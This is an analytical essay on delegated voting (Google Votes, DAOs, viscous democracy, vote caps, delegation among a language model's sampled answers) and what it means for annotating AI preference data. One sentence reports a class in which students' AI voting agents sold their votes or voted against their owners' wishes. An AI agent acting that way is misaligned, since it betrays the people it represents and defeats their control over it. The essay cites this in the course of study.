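A small group of Google engineers built a voting system on the company's internal social network as a side project. *Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) reports that about 15,000 employees cast more than 87,000 votes on 370 issues between March 2012 and February 2015.

The person who created an issue gave it one category, such as "food" or "coding", and employees delegated their votes by category. As in LiquidFeedback, delegates could pass those votes on to other delegates, and employees could override a delegation on any issue by voting directly.

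The designers followed what they called the Golden Rule of Liquid Democracy, under which anyone who delegates a vote must be able to see how the delegate uses it. Google made all votes visible to all employees. Hardt and Lopes also suggest more private arrangements, such as publishing only the votes of people who declare themselves "politicians" and accept delegations.

When a delegate voted, the software notified each delegator, who could override the vote until the issue closed. This would be less useful to annotators. Those who cannot judge a chemistry answer would not be able to tell from the notification that their delegate was wrong, and those who can would see the delegate's choice first, so their judgement would no longer be independent.

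Only 3.6% of the votes cast at Google over three years were delegated. The largest event was a food fair in September 2013, where almost 4,600 employees cast more than 62,000 votes on 25 categories of snacks, and 4.7% of those votes were delegated. These figures imply that the fair accounted for over 90% of the delegated votes, and that only about 1% of the other votes were delegated.

One vegan employee advertised for delegations on a vegan mailing list and received 14. If he voted in every category and none of the 14 voted themselves, he cast 350 votes on their behalf, about an eighth of the fair's delegated votes. Hardt and Lopes consider such advertisements effective, but employees sent 486 and only 355 delegations existed at the end of the period. They also note that nearly all users were new to delegated voting.

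The people who delegated to the vegan probably cared more about sharing a diet than about finding a better judge of snacks. Most of the other issues were also matters of taste, such as T-shirt designs and the burger of the month. One team voted on true-or-false trivia questions, which have correct answers, but Hardt and Lopes do not report how accurate the votes were.

### One token, one vote

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) has no central management and runs largely through code on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The people who hold its tokens vote on its decisions. The tokens can usually be bought and sold, and each normally carries one vote. In many DAOs, holders can delegate their votes while keeping their tokens.

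Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki (2024) studied 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain from 2021 to 2023, covering more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders delegated about 17% of the voting power. Hall's summary of the study, *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, reports that delegates took part in only 33% of votes on average. Hall advises the crypto research team of the investment firm a16z, which published the summary, but these findings are unfavourable to the system.

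Medium-small holders delegated most often. In the Hoover Institution video, Hall calls this consistent with the hope that delegation gives a voice to people who have little reason to follow every proposal. But according to the written summary, the holders who delegated were more often those who already voted, so delegation seems to have given active voters another option more than it brought in people who hadn't been voting.

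Delegates who voted more often received more tokens, so holders did not choose at random. But many holders chose the same few people. Even the most powerful delegates usually controlled a small fraction of all tokens, though their share of the votes cast was much larger because so many tokens went unused. For example, a delegate with 5% of the tokens has a majority if only 9% of tokens are used to vote.

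The way websites present delegates may add to this. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, a study of five major protocols, Messias and Ide (2025) describe how a few highly ranked delegates gain disproportionate influence, regardless of how well they match the wider community's views. Hall recommends that websites for choosing delegates not sort them by how many votes they already hold. Such websites do encourage people to take part, raising delegation by roughly 25% according to the video.

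*Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* (Fan, Shu and Xie, 2025) comes closer to measuring accuracy. Its analysis found that token holders in MakerDAO, one of the earliest DAOs, gave more votes to delegates who acted in their interest. But Charoenwong (2025), in a discussion of the paper, explains that a vote counts as "correct" if it increased value at the moment the deciding vote came in. This measure relies on a market price, which reflects traders' opinions of a decision, and annotators have no such price to consult.

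Token weighting makes all these figures hard to apply to a system with one vote per person. Suppose one investor holds 901 tokens and 99 other people hold one each. If only those 99 delegate, 99% of the people have delegated, but they hold just 9.9% of the voting power. The 17% figure therefore does not show what share of people delegated. The number of voters is also uncertain, because the data show blockchain addresses and one person can control several.

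Concentration of voting power is even harder to compare. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a study of 21 DAOs. In 17 of them, fewer than ten token holders or delegates held a majority of the votes. Some of that power came from buying tokens, whereas annotators who start with one vote each can become super-voters only through delegation. The DAO figures therefore do not predict how powerful those annotators would become. Large token holders also have a financial reason to study a proposal, which an annotator on a fixed fee lacks.

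### Votes that nobody casts

Besides holding too many votes, a delegate can fail to vote, which leaves the ballots delegated to them uncounted. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, call this vote loss and measure it as the share of the electorate whose ballots go uncounted. In one of their examples, six of ten voters prefer the first of two options, but several of them delegate to someone who abstains. The group loses five ballots, and the second option wins.

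Vote loss can make a panel less accurate even when delegations are spread evenly. Suppose a panel has nine experts who are each right 70% of the time and 18 other members who are each right 55% of the time, all independently. If everyone votes directly, the majority is right about 86% of the time. If two of the other members delegate to each expert, every expert holds three votes and there is no super-voter. Accuracy then rises to 90% if all nine experts vote, but falls to 78%, below direct voting, if only three do.

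An annotator who skips a question has decided to leave it to others, but a delegator expects their vote to count and may never learn that it did not. This could happen even at Google, where delegates could avoid notifying their delegators by casting a "personal vote", which counted only once and dropped all the delegations for that issue.

The 33% participation rate is an average across delegates, and the more active delegates hold more votes, so probably less than two-thirds of the delegated votes in the 18 DAOs went uncast. For example, if one delegate holds 90 votes and always takes part, while two others hold five each and never do, average participation is 33% but 90% of the delegated votes are cast. These lost votes still matter, because the people who delegated were often active voters who might otherwise have voted themselves.

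They also had little chance to step in. Many DAOs use a standard program called GovernorBravo or something similar, which fixes each address's voting power when voting on a proposal begins. A delegator who notices halfway through that their delegate is absent cannot take the vote back for that proposal, as they could in LiquidFeedback and Google Votes.

In a feedback system, the inactive delegate would be a chemist who has left the project, used up their paid hours, or never received the question. The comparison would then enter the preference data with fewer judgements or none. A developer should record these missing judgements separately from skips, because only a skip suggests that the question was hard.

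Developers are better placed than DAOs to fix this problem, because they assign and pay for the work. They could send each question to the chosen delegate with a deadline, then return it to the delegator if no answer came. Li and Pournaras propose that voters rank several delegates and also submit a fallback ballot, which counts only if all the delegates fail. In their simulations of targeted delegate failures, this held vote loss to about 3%. With a single delegate and publicly visible delegations, vote loss reached as much as 49%.

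Ranking a list of backups would take annotators little effort. A fallback ballot would take more, because they would have to judge every comparison before delegating it. If the developer already had everyone's judgements, it would make more sense to give the weaker ones less weight than to keep them in reserve.

### Is delegation worse than both alternatives?

Strnad, a law professor at Stanford, argues that liquid democracy may be less accurate than either direct or representative democracy, though its supporters often present it as combining the best of both.

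The argument generously assumes that each question has a correct answer, that everyone wants to find it, and that all voters know exactly how likely they are to be right. A method that does badly under these conditions is unlikely to do well in practice.

Strnad compares delegation with partial abstention, in which people cast only part of their vote. If an expert who is right 80% of the time casts a full vote, someone who is right 55% of the time should cast about 14% of a vote. This reproduces the weighted-majority rule, and each voter needs to know only their own competence and a shared reference number. As with skipping a question, voters don't have to find good delegates or know how many votes those delegates already hold.

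In Strnad's main example, 3,000 voters are each right about 52.5% of the time and one expert is right 73.1% of the time. Direct voting is right 99.7% of the time. If everyone delegates to the most competent person, the expert decides alone and accuracy falls to 73.1%. Strnad cites the theorem of Kahng and colleagues, the Columbia experiments and the popularity of a few delegates in Hall and Miyazaki's data as signs that the problem extends beyond this example.

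Real voters delegate much less than the voters in this example, but accuracy falls well before everyone has delegated, as in the star of 101 people. If 17% of the 3,000 delegated, all to the expert, accuracy would be 73.1%. Even at Google's rate of 3.6%, it would fall to about 93%.

The result depends much more on the crowd's size and on how independent its members' errors are. The next table shows the effect of changing each in turn, starting from one vote per person.

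| The expert's companions | Direct voting | Everyone delegates to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people who err independently | 99.7% | 73.1% |
| 3,000 people who all copy the same source | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 8 people who err independently | 61.7% | 73.1% |

Strnad warns about direct voting when voters share a source, but does not apply this case to the delegation example, where it reverses the result. Group size can also reverse it. In a group of one expert and eight others, the expert deserves more weight than the others combined, so complete delegation is the best possible rule. Direct voting does better only when the group has about 135 members. A developer who collects a few judgements on each comparison, from annotators who may consult the same websites, is in a situation closer to the last two rows than to the first.

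The claim about representative democracy is less well supported. Strnad notes that the cap in Kahng and colleagues' Greedy Cap mechanism would produce many delegates with similar numbers of votes, much like a parliament, and infers that some forms of representative democracy might also do better than liquid democracy. But Greedy Cap is a form of delegation, so its success supports capping delegates' votes rather than electing delegates.

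A parliament's accuracy would depend on whom the voters elected. If the 3,001 people in the example chose 101 representatives who were each right 52.5% of the time, a majority of them would be right about 69% of the time, which is worse than leaving everything to the expert. If each representative were right 55% of the time, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. Voters have to recognise better judges under either system, and Strnad offers no evidence that they recognise them more reliably in elections.

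Strnad also proves that delegation can reach the highest possible accuracy in three steps if people can divide their votes, watch each other's delegations and delegate again. Everyone first splits their votes among the people whose competence they know, in proportion to the ideal weights. Others can infer those weights from the split, and where people's circles of acquaintance overlap, the information spreads until everyone knows all the weights. They then divide their votes accordingly, and finally everyone votes. This requires far more knowledge than annotators are likely to have, but it shows that much of the damage comes from delegating a whole vote to one person.

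Partial abstention also has a weakness, as Strnad acknowledges, because people may misjudge their own competence. In an annotation tool, it would mean asking people how confident they are and weighting their answers accordingly. Someone who is right 55% of the time but reports 90% confidence would get about 11 times the weight they deserve. With delegation, colleagues can at least withhold their votes from such a person.

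Strnad sees more promise in having a large token holder choose a varied set of delegates, divide its votes among them and guarantee their independence. The firm a16z runs such a programme. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it already decides whose judgements count. It could divide the votes on chemistry questions among several independent chemists, so that annotators couldn't all choose the same one. But it would then have to find good chemists itself, without using what the annotators know about each other.

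## Designs that limit super-voters

A voting system can keep super-voters from emerging by spreading votes among several acceptable delegates, reducing the weight of votes that have been passed on many times, hiding which delegates are already popular, or capping the number of votes one person may hold. All four make voting weights more equal, but they make a group more accurate only if the votes go to people who judge well.

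Two groups of nine people show the difference. In each, six people delegate to the same expert, who then holds seven votes. The other two cast their own votes, and everyone's errors are independent.

- **The three-expert group:** as in earlier examples, the three experts are each right 80% of the time and the six delegators 55% of the time.
- **The one-expert group:** the chosen expert is right 90% of the time, but the two others who vote are right only 60% of the time. The six delegators are guessing.

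If a designer divides the six delegated votes evenly, three people hold three votes each, and the effective number of voters rises from 1.6 to 3 in both groups. Accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6% in the three-expert group but falls from 90% to 79.2% in the one-expert group.

### Naming more than one delegate

Gölz and colleagues propose that people name several acceptable delegates and let an algorithm choose one of them. The algorithm first maximizes the number of votes that reach someone who votes, then minimizes the largest voting weight. If all six delegators in the three-expert group named all three experts, it would produce the even split.

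The aim is to keep the largest number of votes held by any one voter as low as possible. Each delegator must pass their own vote and any they have received to a single person, like water that can leave each junction in a network through only one pipe. The choices of delegate depend on one another because votes move in blocks. If 20 people have delegated to Ben, who would accept either Chloe or David, switching Ben from Chloe to David moves 21 votes at once.

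This makes the best solution hard to find. Gölz and colleagues prove that with *V* final voters, it is NP-hard to guarantee that the largest weight is within a factor of ½ log₂ *V* of the smallest possible, even if nobody names more than two delegates. An existing algorithm for the water problem guarantees a factor of 1 + ln *V*. For 64 final voters, the first factor is 3 and the second is about 5.2.

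These are worst-case results, and the problem was much easier in simulations. Standard optimisation software found exact solutions for networks as large as the biggest real liquid democracy platforms. A simple greedy rule came close to the best result and was far faster. For each delegator in turn, it finds the final voter each option leads to and picks the one with fewer votes.

In theory, letting each delegator name two people instead of one greatly reduces the largest weight any voter holds. In Gölz and colleagues' model, votes build up much as they do in upward delegation, with people joining one at a time and either voting or delegating to random earlier arrivals. If half of them delegate and each names one person, the first voter can expect about 1,130 votes in a group of a million. If each delegator names two people and the greedy rule chooses between them, the largest weight in a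 group of *n* people is log₂(ln *n*), which is about 3.8 for a million people, plus an amount that stays bounded as the group grows.

Letting newcomers name two possible delegates limits super-voters if each vote goes to the option that leads to the person with fewer votes. Someone who already holds many votes then gains another only if both options lead to people with at least as many. If such people hold 10% of all votes, a newcomer who names one delegate at random adds to their total 10% of the time, but a newcomer who names two does so only 1% of the time. Choosing between the two options at random would lose this benefit.

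People do not choose delegates at random, so the team also ran simulations with 5,000 people in which someone who had already received *c* nominations attracted new ones in proportion to

(1 + *c*)<sup>γ</sup>

Popularity has no effect at γ = 0, but at γ = 1 a person with nine nominations is ten times as likely to attract the next one as a person with none. Letting delegators name a second person still reduced the largest weight considerably at γ = 1, while a third and fourth added little. Much of the benefit remained when only some delegators named two people. At γ = 2, the benefit disappeared because 99% of delegators named the same person twice. Gölz and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but they had no real delegations to check it against because the Pirate Party's data protection officer could not share the party's records.

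Splitting each vote among several delegates would make the computation easy, but it barely lowered the largest weight in the simulations. Delegators would also have many representatives to monitor. Grossi and colleagues list partial delegation among the topics that still need research.

Gölz and colleagues aim to equalise power and make no claim about accuracy. Their algorithm treats all of a person's nominees as equally good, which could make an annotation project less accurate. An annotator might name a cardiologist and, as a backup, a colleague who reads a lot about health. The algorithm would send the vote to the colleague whenever the cardiologist held more votes. In the one-expert group, this would lower accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. A developer could reduce the risk by asking people to name a second delegate only if they trust that person as much as the first. Requiring a second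 name would increase the risk, and Gölz and colleagues warn that people might then add someone very popular who is unlikely to be given the vote.

### Votes that shrink with distance

In *Viscous Democracy for Social Networks* (2011), Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues propose that a vote lose some of its value each time someone passes it on. They designed the system for online networks, where people have many weak ties. They argue that you may trust your delegate without trusting your delegate's delegate, whom you may never have met.

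Each step multiplies the vote by a factor α between 0 and 1. A final voter's weight is therefore

*w* = 1 + Σα<sup>*d*</sup>

where the sum covers everyone whose vote reaches the final voter, and *d* is the number of steps it takes. With a factor of 0.8, a direct delegation is worth 0.8 votes, one that takes two steps is worth 0.64, and one that takes ten steps is worth about 0.11.

| Who delegates to the final voter | Weight without decay | Weight at a factor of 0.8 |
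|---|---|---|
| A chain of 10 people | 11 | 4.6 |
| A star of 10 people | 11 | 9 |
| A chain of 100 people | 101 | 5 |
| A star of 100 people | 101 | 81 |

With a decay factor of 0.8, even an endless chain of delegations gives a weight of only 5. But someone at the centre of a star, who receives every delegation directly, loses only a fifth of the delegated votes. In the tennis task described earlier, one person in a group of 36 received 28 delegations, 11 of them directly. At the same factor, that person would still have had a weight of at least 12.9, against at most seven for the rest of the group combined. The result in the three-expert group would not change either, unless the factor were below one sixth.

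Grossi and Nitsche use the same formula for expected weight when people can suspend their delegations by voting. In their model, a vote that doesn't reach the delegate still counts in full because someone else has cast it, whereas under decay the missing part of the vote is lost. People could avoid this loss by delegating directly to a well-known expert, which would replace chains of delegation with stars, where many people delegate to the same person.

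*Liquid FM* (Boldi, Monti and colleagues, 2015) describes a Facebook app that used the system to recommend music. For each of nine genres, users could choose up to three songs, delegate to a friend, or both. The developers set the factor at 0.75. Song recommendations have no correct answer, so the app could not show which factor gives the most accurate results.

Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2024), in *Optimizing Viscous Democracy*, looked for the most accurate factor and found that it depends on who is at the end of the long chains. In one of their examples, a final voter who is right 90% of the time has a chain of four delegators, while two other final voters have one delegator each. Without decay, the weights are 5, 2 and 2, so the first voter decides alone. Below a factor of about 0.85, the other two can outvote the first. If they are each right 80% of the time, accuracy rises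 from 90% to 92.8%. If they are each right only 40% of the time, it falls to 59.2%. (The paper gives 77.2%, but this does not follow from the competences it states.)

In another example, an intermediate factor is best. Six final voters are right 80% of the time and have four direct delegators each. Three others guess, and each is at the end of a chain of 29 delegators.

| Factor | Group is right |
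|---|---|
| 1 (no decay) | 55% |
| 0.8 | 91% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | 94% |
| 0 (delegated votes count for nothing) | 91% |

Without decay, the three guessers hold three-quarters of the votes. A decay factor of 0.8 reduces their weight to about that of the better judges, and a factor between 0.25 and 0.5 reduces it further.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 on random networks. No decay was usually best when voters' average competence was below one half. Above one half, the best factor was usually between 0 and 0.5, and accuracy was up to 10–20% higher than with ordinary liquid democracy. In groups where a few people attracted most of the delegations, the best factor approached zero.

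A factor of zero has the same effect as letting all the delegators skip the question. Armstrong and colleagues call this a form of direct democracy, but the delegators do not vote. Their results suggest that many of these groups would have done about as well if the delegators had simply skipped the question. The results do not show that decay beats direct voting by everyone, because the comparison leaves out the delegators' own judgements. Also, most of the simulated voters delegated only to more competent people, which real voters often fail to do.

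### Hiding who is popular

Decay does little about stars, which can form when people copy each other's choice of delegate. Li and Pournaras try to prevent this copying with sealed delegation. Each person encrypts their choice and posts it to a public ledger. Committee members each hold part of the key and can combine the parts only after voting closes. Everyone can then see all the delegations and check the count. An AI developer who runs the annotation software could do without the encryption and hide the delegations until a batch of questions was finished.

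The study uses data from Aarau, a Swiss town where 1,700 residents cast valid ballots on how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs on local projects. Of these voters, 222 also answered surveys about themselves. Nobody in Aarau delegated a vote, so the study simulates the delegations.

Li and Pournaras gave each of the 222 people an expertise score, based mainly on how confident they felt about local politics, how connected they felt to the town and how often they met its officials. They assumed that the half with the lowest scores would delegate to the top tenth, and would prefer people of similar age, neighbourhood and political views. For open delegation, they also assumed that popular delegates would attract more delegators, using the same formula as Gölz and colleagues but with a herding strength *h* in place of γ.

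Under sealed delegation (*h* = 0), 14% of delegators had the most popular delegate as their first choice. That share rose to 64% at *h* = 1.5 and 94% at *h* = 3. Nobody has measured *h* for delegation, but a study of 47 online social networks found values between about 0 and 1.5 for a comparable effect, so 3 is probably too high.

In a separate simulation, 150 artificial voters could delegate to other voters who had themselves delegated. None of the voters were modelled on the residents of Aarau. The table gives the results from 15 runs.

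| Delegations during voting | Effective number of voters | Largest share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Open | About 1 | Nearly 100% |
| Sealed | About 10 | About 24% |

The open result follows largely from the simulation's assumptions. Li and Pournaras attribute it to "strongly superlinear" attachment, in which a delegate with twice the following attracts more than twice as many newcomers, so one person is bound to end up with nearly all the followers. But in the study of 47 networks, 70% showed less than proportional growth. The simulation therefore shows the effect of strong herding, but it doesn't measure how strongly real delegators herd.

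Even in the sealed result, voting power is far from equal. Assuming voters err independently, a group with an effective number of 10 final voters, each right 70% of the time, would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single super-voter. If all 150 voted directly, the group would be right about 99% of the time, even if each voter were right only 60% of the time.

Li and Pournaras define accuracy for Aarau as agreement with the result that all 222 people's own ballots would have produced. They compare the projects two at a time and count how often both results prefer the same one. By this measure, sealed delegation scored about 0.83, and open delegation fell to 0.76 at the highest herding strength. If the less expert half had not taken part, the score would have been 0.847. Delegation did slightly worse because the delegates' tastes differed from the delegators'. The delegates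 were older on average and gave few points to a free clothes exchange that the delegators liked, so the exchange lost its funding in 98% of the runs. These scores measure how well the result represented the residents, so they don't establish whether sealing would help annotators find a correct answer.

Sealing could even make a group less accurate if popularity is a sign of skill. In the six experiments among acquaintances, the most competent participants received almost twice their proportional share of delegations, so a newcomer who knew nobody could have learned something from the delegation counts. But early choices can be mistaken, and once people start copying them, the counts become a weaker sign of skill. A developer could avoid this problem by showing annotators each candidate's score on test questions instead of their delegation count.

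Sealing is also harder to maintain over a long project. When the first batch ends and the delegations become public, everyone can see who was popular before choosing delegates for the second batch. Annotators need to know where their own vote went and how it was cast, but not how many others chose the same delegate, so the developer could give each annotator a private record and never publish the totals.

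### Capping the number of votes

Even with sealing, many people can independently choose the same well-known expert, but a hard cap limits how much weight that expert can hold. The theoretical results of Kahng and colleagues support a cap that grows slowly with the group, but anyone running a real system also has to decide what happens to votes above the cap. The table compares three rules for handling these surplus votes when the cap is three, which leaves four surplus votes in each group of nine.

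| Arrangement | Three-expert group | One-expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes directly | 80.6% | 66.3% |
| No cap, so one expert holds seven votes | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Cap of three, and surplus votes are lost | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Cap of three, and surplus votes return to their owners | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| Cap of three, and surplus votes move to the other two final voters | 89.6% | 79.2% |

Discarding the surplus votes doesn't change the outcome here, because the expert's three votes still outnumber the two cast by the others. A cap on the number of votes may therefore not limit a person's power when few people vote.

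Returning the votes makes their owners judge a question they had wanted to avoid. This helps the three-expert group, where the owners know a little about the question, and hurts the one-expert group, where they are guessing. The one-expert group would do better if the owners could skip the question, because the expert would then decide alone, as under the rule that discards the votes. Unlike under that rule, the owners would know that their votes had not counted.

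Moving the surplus works well when people have named good alternatives, but the cap may not leave room for every vote. If ten people delegate to two final voters, who can each hold at most three votes including their own, only four of the ten can be placed. *On Parameterized Complexity of Liquid Democracy* (Dey, Maiti and Sharma, 2020) studies how hard it is to tell whether every vote will fit when delegators name several people. The problem is NP-complete even with a cap of three, and also when there are only three final voters. It becomes easy if votes can be split. The difficulty should rarely trouble a developer, since an annotation panel is small enough for ordinary optimisation software.

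A cap is awkward to run because it has to count votes that arrive through other people. Suppose the cap is three votes, Chloe holds two, and Ben delegates the three he holds to her. The system could reject all three, or accept one and have to choose whose to accept. If it accepted votes in order of arrival, annotators would have a reason to delegate early, before thinking about whom to trust.

People can also get around a cap. Gölz and colleagues cite LiquidFeedback's developers, who argue that anyone can delegate informally by asking a preferred delegate how they voted and copying the answer. If the four people whose votes came back in the three-expert group did this, the expert would again control seven votes. The official record would show one person with three votes and six with one each, an effective number of 5.4, while the true figure would be 1.6. The group would be right 80% of the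 time, as it was without the cap, and the developer could no longer see why. For this reason, Gölz and colleagues prefer to let people name additional delegates voluntarily.

Trading votes has a similar effect. Li and Pournaras report that people can openly buy delegated voting power on individual proposals in Arbitrum, a blockchain organisation. If each delegate were capped at three votes, a buyer who wanted 30 could pay ten delegates without any of them exceeding the cap. One person with several accounts could also get around the cap, without paying anyone.

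Annotators have less reason to buy votes, but those paid per comparison can save time by copying, for example by sharing answers in a group chat. A cap that kept sending hard questions back to them would make this more tempting. A developer could make copying harder by randomizing the order of the two responses for each annotator, so that telling others to "choose the first one" wouldn't help. It could also check for pairs of annotators who make the same mistakes on test questions more often than chance would explain. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because two good chemists working separately should often agree. Shared mistakes don't prove copying, though, since both annotators may have relied on the same misleading website. Either way, their judgements are not independent, and the developer should count them as less than two votes.

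## Delegation among a language model's own answers, and AI systems as delegates

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Developers usually keep the most common answer, which amounts to direct voting among the model's attempts. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Yasushi Sakai, Allen Song and Kent Larson of the MIT Media Lab replaced that vote with delegation and got slightly more questions right. The voters in their test are batches of answers, so it can't show how people would delegate. But it covers 12,032 questions with known answers, far more than the experiments on people.

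### How batches of answers delegate

The team asked a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, each question 128 times. Each time, the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose from up to ten options. The team divided the answers into 16 groups of eight and treated each group as a voter whose choice was the group's most common answer.

A group keeps part of its vote for that answer and passes on the rest. The share it keeps depends on how far its eight attempts agree:

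α = 1 − (−Σ*s* ln *s* + (*K* − 1)/16) / ln 8

Here *s* is the share of attempts that gave each answer, and *K* is the number of different answers. The sum is the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, and the term with *K* corrects for the small number of attempts. A group that agrees completely keeps its whole vote. A group split seven to one keeps about 0.8 of its vote, and a group with five attempts for one answer and one each for three others keeps about 0.4.

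Each group passes the rest of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. A second model converts the text of each attempt into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. All attempts at a question have similar lists because they discuss the same subject, so the team subtracts the question's average list before comparing them. Each group divides this share of its vote in proportion to similarity and gives nothing to groups with negative similarity.

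Suppose there are only three groups. Groups 1 and 2 choose answer A but keep only 0.4 of their votes, while group 3 chooses B and keeps 0.8. Each splits the rest evenly between the other two. The voting matrix shows where each vote goes:

| Recipient | From group 1 | From group 2 | From group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Group 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Group 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
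| Answer A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the first round, A and B receive 0.8 votes each. The other 1.4 votes go to the groups, with 0.4 to group 1, 0.4 to group 2 and 0.6 to group 3. The groups divide them in the same proportions as before, which gives A another 0.32 and B another 0.48. Fewer votes move in each round, and the totals settle at 1.375 for A and 1.625 for B, so B wins although two of the three groups chose A. To find these totals directly, one adds a column for each answer, in which the answer keeps everything it receives, and multiplies the matrix by itself until it stops changing.

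Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues (2025), in *Propagational Proxy Voting*, had already used such a matrix for human voters, in an experiment with 69 students on how to allocate a budget.

### When delegation overturns a majority

The 2026 paper gives an exact condition for a simplified case with two answers. Suppose *k* groups choose the leading answer A and *m* groups choose B, making *n* in total. All groups on the same side keep the same share α, and send the same fraction λ of what they pass on to the other side. Let *r* = (1 − α)/α, the ratio of votes passed on to votes kept. B then wins if and only if

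*n*(*r*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>) > *k* − *m*

In the three-group example, the left side is 3 × (1.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1) = 1.5, which exceeds the majority's lead of 1. If groups 1 and 2 had kept half their votes, the left side would have been 0.75 and A would have won. A majority is completely safe if its groups keep at least *n*/(*n* + *k* − *m*) of their votes, which is two-thirds for a 12–4 majority.

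The condition correctly predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions the team tested. However, the majority answer usually still wins, and the paper's error rates imply that always predicting "no change" would have been right about 87% of the time.

In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated arguments, while the six had reasoned in much the same way. As a result, more than half of the votes the ten delegated went to the six, and the right answer won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

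The method thus treats similar reasoning as grounds for trusting a minority. That would be risky with human annotators, because six people who had consulted the same faulty website would also reason alike. The condition doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the method fails when the model is more consistent in its mistakes than in its correct answers. In an engineering question with a 7–7 tie, the groups with the wrong answer had more internal agreement and won.

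### How much did delegation help?

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The team called a question non-trivial if no answer had 12 or more of the 16 votes.

| Method | All 12,032 questions | 8,099 non-trivial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single group | 35.8% | not reported |
| Majority vote of the 16 groups | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| Delegation | 42.2% | 30.2% |
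| Ceiling: at least one group is right | 44.7% | 33.9% |

Delegation was right and majority voting wrong on 366 of the non-trivial questions, and the reverse was true on 185. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison favours delegation in two ways.

First, the team counted every tied majority vote as wrong, while delegation usually picks a winner. If the correct answer was one of two tied leaders on 200 questions, a coin toss would have got about 100 of them right and cut the overall gain from 1.5 percentage points to about 0.7. The paper doesn't report how many of the 366 wins were ties.

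Second, the majority vote counted 16 group choices, not the 128 attempts behind them. Suppose two groups of eight each favour A over B by five to three, and a third is unanimous for B. A wins the group vote by two to one, but B has 14 of the 24 attempts. Some of delegation's gain may therefore come from recovering information that the grouping discarded. A plain vote of all 128 attempts, the usual method, would have been a better baseline.

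The team attributes the entire gain to deciding when to delegate. They tried five rules for how much of its vote a group keeps, and accuracy varied with the rule. They also tried to choose better delegates by favouring groups with higher scores on four measures of quality. None of the scores helped. Of the 25 combinations tested, including five with no quality score, 11 gave significantly worse results. The team argues that quality scores are unnecessary because a weak group passes on most of the votes it receives.

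The choice of delegate still mattered. When the team didn't subtract each question's average, all the groups looked about equally similar and spread their votes almost evenly. This is nearly the same as weighting each group by its consistency, and the gain over majority voting disappeared. In the philosophy question, consistency alone would also have favoured the wrong answer. Similarity of reasoning therefore helped in choosing delegates, even though explicit quality scores did not.

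Asking the model whether its answers were correct did not help. The quarter of groups with the highest self-ratings were right 32% of the time, below the 35% average for all groups, while the most consistent quarter were right 59% of the time. An annotation tool could use a similar signal by occasionally repeating a comparison and suggesting that annotators who change their answers delegate their votes.

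All of this evidence comes from one small model answering multiple-choice questions. Its voters also share errors, so more attempts don't help when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. On more than half of the questions, none of the 16 groups chose the correct answer, so redistributing their votes could not have helped.

### People who delegate to an AI system

Human voters could also choose an AI system as their delegate. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) credits Hidalgo with introducing the idea in 2018 as "augmented democracy". In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each piece of legislation according to its owner's preferences.

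In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for 746 people to help divide an AI safety budget: joining a discussion with AI agents, having an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single system. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. An agent's influence also depended on its underlying model, so two people with the same opinions could have unequal influence if they used different companies' products.

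*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where 159 agents debate on behalf of their users. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those written after interviewing users about the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, against 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, on a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews, but it suggests that the opinions partly reflected the habits of the agents' models. People who delegate to separate agents may therefore get less variety than they expect.

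Other evidence is mixed. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study found that artificial delegates standing in for absent voters gave budget results similar to those with full turnout. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a system that voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight blockchain organisations and mostly agreed with the human results. The paper also reports that nobody has used any of the five AI governance systems it reviews for real decisions. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a class in which one student's agent sold its vote on every proposal and another always voted against its owner's preferences.

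These projects test whether an agent represents someone's views or matches a human decision, not whether people judge AI answers more accurately when they delegate to an AI system.

### One delegate for everyone

Votes could become more concentrated with AI delegates than with human ones. A chemist has limited time and probably knows little about contract law, so annotators need other delegates for other topics. A capable AI system can judge every topic at any hour. If it also had the highest test score in every topic, which is possible, delegating by topic would no longer spread the votes. It would also rarely miss a vote, which removes one of the main reasons to choose another delegate.

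AI may already be taking on a similar role in shareholder votes. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* mentions reports that JPMorgan is replacing its human proxy advisers, who recommend how to vote, with an AI system covering $7 trillion of client assets.

A cap on voting weight would not solve the problem if annotators could choose among many copies of the same model. Ten copies with ten votes each look like ten delegates, but they tend to make the same mistakes. The effective number of voters used so far depends only on voting weights and would be 10. If *n* judges have equal weights and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, a similar formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

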